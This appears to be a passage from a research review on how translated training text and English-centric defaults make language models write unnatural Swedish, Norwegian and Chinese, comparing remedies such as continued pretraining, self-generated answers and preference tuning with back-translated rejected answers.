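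The models also learned traces that the source language left in translated text. A model trained on translations from one language was better at predicting translations from languages with similar syntax. The correlation between syntactic similarity and prediction error was weak (about −0.23), and the texts also differed in topic, but the result supports the second proposed cause, which depends on models learning such traces.

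Later training on native text may repair some of the damage from training on translated text. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) describes models trained first on machine-translated Indonesian or Tamil and then briefly on native text. These models predicted native writing at least as well as models trained only on the same amount of native text. During the native phase, their grammar scores rose by about 2 to 7 percentage points in Indonesian and 7 to 11 in Tamil. Translated text can therefore be useful where native text is scarce, especially if training on native text follows.

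### Post-training on translated answers

Developers often do the opposite and train on the translated text last. Few languages have large collections of instructions and answers written by native speakers, so developers translate English ones. In the second part of the Swedish study, Kunz measured how tuning on translated instructions affected three models. The table shows how often each model chose the better sentence before and after tuning.

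| Type of sentence pair | Small model, Swedish only | Small model, English then Swedish | Llama 3 8B with Scandinavian training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiomatic or translated-sounding | 58.2% → 50.0% | 69.4% → 50.0% | 82.1% → 59.7% |
| Correct or altered idiom | 63.2% → 48.5% | 81.8% → 68.4% | 94.1% → 88.9% |
| Correct or wrong word choice | 77.2% → 72.6% | 85.6% → 80.6% | 90.2% → 87.5% |
| Correct sentence, or one with swapped or missing words | 90.0% → 86.4% | 95.8% → 93.9% | 98.6% → 98.2% |

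The largest model kept nearly all its grammar but lost most of its preference for idiomatic Swedish. In the small models, the loss came early in tuning, so reducing the amount of translated data somewhat might not prevent it.

For the small models, Kunz told the translation system to write natural Swedish, and a check of 20 conversations found little obvious translationese. Traces of translation that a reader hardly notices might still shift a model's preferences, but Kunz acknowledges that the formal, technical style of the instructions could also be responsible. The study has no comparison with native Swedish instructions, so it can't separate the effect of translation from that of instruction tuning in general.

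*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of tuning a model that had received extensive Norwegian pretraining, using the same Norwegian prompts for both. One version learned to imitate answers translated from English. The other first learned the conversation format from 1,000 English examples, then wrote its own Norwegian answers. A second model scored these answers, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

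Five native speakers compared the fluency of the two versions on 100 prompts. The version trained on its own answers had a win rate of 67.5%, counting ties as half a win. About a third of the comparisons were ties. The remaining difference came mostly from occasional traces of translation in the other version.

The two versions differed in training method as well as text, so Samuel and colleagues also tested changing only the 1,000 opening examples. The final model scored 94.2 out of 100 on an automatic measure of fluency with English examples, and 91.0 with the same examples translated into Norwegian. Going through the English examples four times instead of once lowered the score only to 92.8.

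In this test, Norwegian text translated from English did more harm than English text. Better translation also helped. Among models trained to imitate translated answers, fluency scores ranged from 68.2 with a small, traditional translation system to 85.7 with the largest system tested. The automatic fluency measure was trained partly on sentences translated into English and back, so it is especially sensitive to traces of translation. Its ratings matched the native speakers' choices in 85.5% of the cases where they had a clear preference.

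### Judges and preference data

The model that scores the answers could introduce its own English bias. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that some automatic judges almost always favour English answers, even when the question is in another language. Rewarding a model according to such judgements could teach it to answer in English.

A judge that is not fluent in Norwegian can still help train a model that is. Samuel and colleagues tried eight judges and found almost no correlation (0.07) between a judge's fluency and that of the model it helped to train. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B scored 39.0 for its own Norwegian, but the model trained with its judgements scored 93.1. The judge only rates answers that the trained model has written, so the judge's awkward phrasing never enters the training text.

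The language of the training prompts can also affect accuracy. In *CroCo* (2026), the choice of prompt language in preference data had effects ranging from a 1.2-point gain in German to a 4.7-point loss in French. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) reports an average accuracy across languages of 71.5% after reinforcement learning on German problems, compared with 62.7% after training on English problems. Neither result shows whether the models' wording became more natural.

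### Conventions that writers seldom state

To test the fourth cause, researchers would have to vary how often the training text reveals a convention. Davis and van Schijndel did this in their artificial language, where networks learned to attach relative clauses high only when about half of the relative clauses in training attached high. No one seems to have run a similar experiment on "this" and "that" or on which side of a ball counts as its front.

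Kunz's Swedish models offer indirect evidence. As training continued, the idioms the small models still got wrong were increasingly the rare ones. But the version of Llama with Scandinavian training learned one rare idiom, *Inte för allt smör i Småland* ("not for all the butter in Småland"), which appeared only 1,269 times in the web text Kunz searched.

The same model still preferred *Jag njuter av att rita*, a literal translation of "I enjoy drawing", to the more idiomatic *Jag tycker om att rita*. A model may need only a few examples to learn an unusual fixed phrase, because the words in the phrase strongly predict one another. A preference for one everyday wording over another is harder to learn if the training text also contains the literal version.

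Kunz suspects that idiomatic language is also more common in speech than in writing. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on extra transcripts of Swedish conversations and another copy on the same number of words of written Swedish. If the explanation is right, the first copy should improve more on everyday phrases.

### Preference tuning for natural Chinese

Guo and colleagues tried to correct unnatural Chinese directly. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt. The preferred answer was native Chinese text, and the rejected one was the same text after a model had translated it into English and back.

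Both answers have roughly the same content, so the difference should mainly teach the model about wording. To keep it that way, the researchers removed pairs that had too few words in common, as well as pairs that were nearly identical. Training then reduces the quantity

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

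where x is the prompt, y₊ the native answer and y₋ the back-translated one. The probabilities π come from the model during training and π₀ from the model before it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the pairs affect the model.

At the start, π and π₀ are equal, so L is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the native answer and halves that of the back-translated one, L falls to 0.626 with β = 0.1. Training therefore rewards the model for moving away from the back-translated wording relative to where it began, even if it already preferred the native answer.

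Guo and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 separately on school essays and on answers to general questions. They generated one set of rejected answers with Llama and another with Qwen. For each measure, the table shows the better of the two results. A lower distance means more natural Chinese.

| Distance from native Chinese | Llama 3.1: before → after | Qwen2: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Essays, vocabulary | 34.89 → 34.56 | 41.45 → 40.58 |
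| Essays, sentence structure | 12.63 → 11.75 | 22.66 → 21.46 |
| Question answering, vocabulary | 28.05 → 28.01 | 28.09 → 26.92 |
| Question answering, sentence structure | 12.19 → 9.44 | 12.25 → 10.78 |

The clearest gain was in Llama's answers to questions, where the distance from native writing in sentence structure fell by 23%. In its essays, the best reduction was 7%, and vocabulary hardly changed. When Llama itself generated the rejected answers, the structure of its essays barely improved (12.59) and their vocabulary became slightly less natural (35.06). Even after tuning, Qwen2's essays were further from native writing than Llama's were before tuning.

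The tuning did not lower scores on CMMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning in Chinese. Llama's score rose from 55.4% to at most 55.6%, and Qwen2's from 80.1% to at most 80.5%. The researchers warn that tuning on tasks that depend more on specific knowledge might change what a model knows and lead it to invent facts.

These gains do not prove that English caused the original problem. The preferred answers came from the same kinds of essays and answers that the researchers used as their standard, so the models may have learned the style of those texts. Guo and colleagues also tried rejected answers that a model had paraphrased without translating them into English. Back-translation worked only slightly better, so most of the gain may not depend on English. However, the same models wrote the paraphrases, which could therefore contain English patterns too. Back-translation through Japanese or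 Russian would be a better comparison.

A shortage of native text also limits the method. After removing short answers from a large multilingual dataset, the researchers had 958 French examples left, too few for their purposes.

### Comparing the remedies

The following results come from different models and measures, so the sizes of the gains are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost or limit |
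|---|---|---|
| Prompting in the target language | Chinese consistently became more natural; French results varied by model | Little effort for users |
| Naming the country | In English prompts, naming China reduced the distance from Chinese survey scores by 30% | Changes the values expressed; effect on wording unknown |
| Preference tuning | Distance in sentence structure fell by 5% to 23% in the best runs | Requires native answers |
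| Training on a model's own answers | Native speakers favoured it over translated answers, with a score of 67.5% | Requires a model that already writes fluently |
| Continued pretraining | Preference for idiomatic Swedish rose from 57% to just over 80% in Llama 3 8B | Requires much native text; the model may forget facts |
| Building a model for one language | Better than large multilingual models in Japanese, but worse in French | Expensive, and may lose useful transfer from English |

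Prompting in Chinese doesn't change the model's weights, so its success shows that the model has already learned more natural Chinese than it produces after English instructions. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mix of languages in instruction tuning could explain why prompting in the target language works better for Chinese than for French. Naming a country also draws on knowledge the model already has. Where either method works, a lack of relevant training text can't be the whole cause.

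Continued pretraining is the best-supported way to make a model prefer native wording. In the CALQUE test by Nakai and colleagues, further training in Japanese or Chinese improved Llama 2's performance on sentences in that language. This result supports the view that too little text in the target language contributes to English-centric defaults. However, it does not distinguish a shortage of native text from an excess of translated text, because adding native text also reduces the proportion of translated text.

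The extra training can also erase knowledge. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (2025) reports that a model with further Swedish training learned many facts about Sweden but forgot others. Mixing in some of the original training text might limit this, but would leave less room for new Swedish text.

Building a model for one language from the start has had less consistent results. Kunz's Swedish-only model did worse than the one that began with English, and the French model Lucie failed more often in French than the large multilingual models in CALQUE. If English text were the main problem, removing it should help more reliably. Models built for one language are often smaller or older, so their failures do not rule out English influence, but they suggest that a developer should not give up the benefits of English text merely to avoid its conventions.

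Post-training can undo an earlier remedy. In the Swedish study, tuning on translated instructions erased most of Llama's gains from Scandinavian pretraining. Samuel and colleagues' method avoids this by never training the model on translated answers, but it depends on the model already being fluent from pretraining.

When developers have to train on translations, improving them first may work better than correcting the model's output afterwards. In *Lost in Literalism* (2025), models trained to translate using reference translations that GPT-4 had made more natural produced more natural-sounding translations than models whose output was polished afterwards. The experiment covered only translation, and no one seems to have tested whether treating instruction data the same way would preserve a model's preference for idiomatic Swedish.
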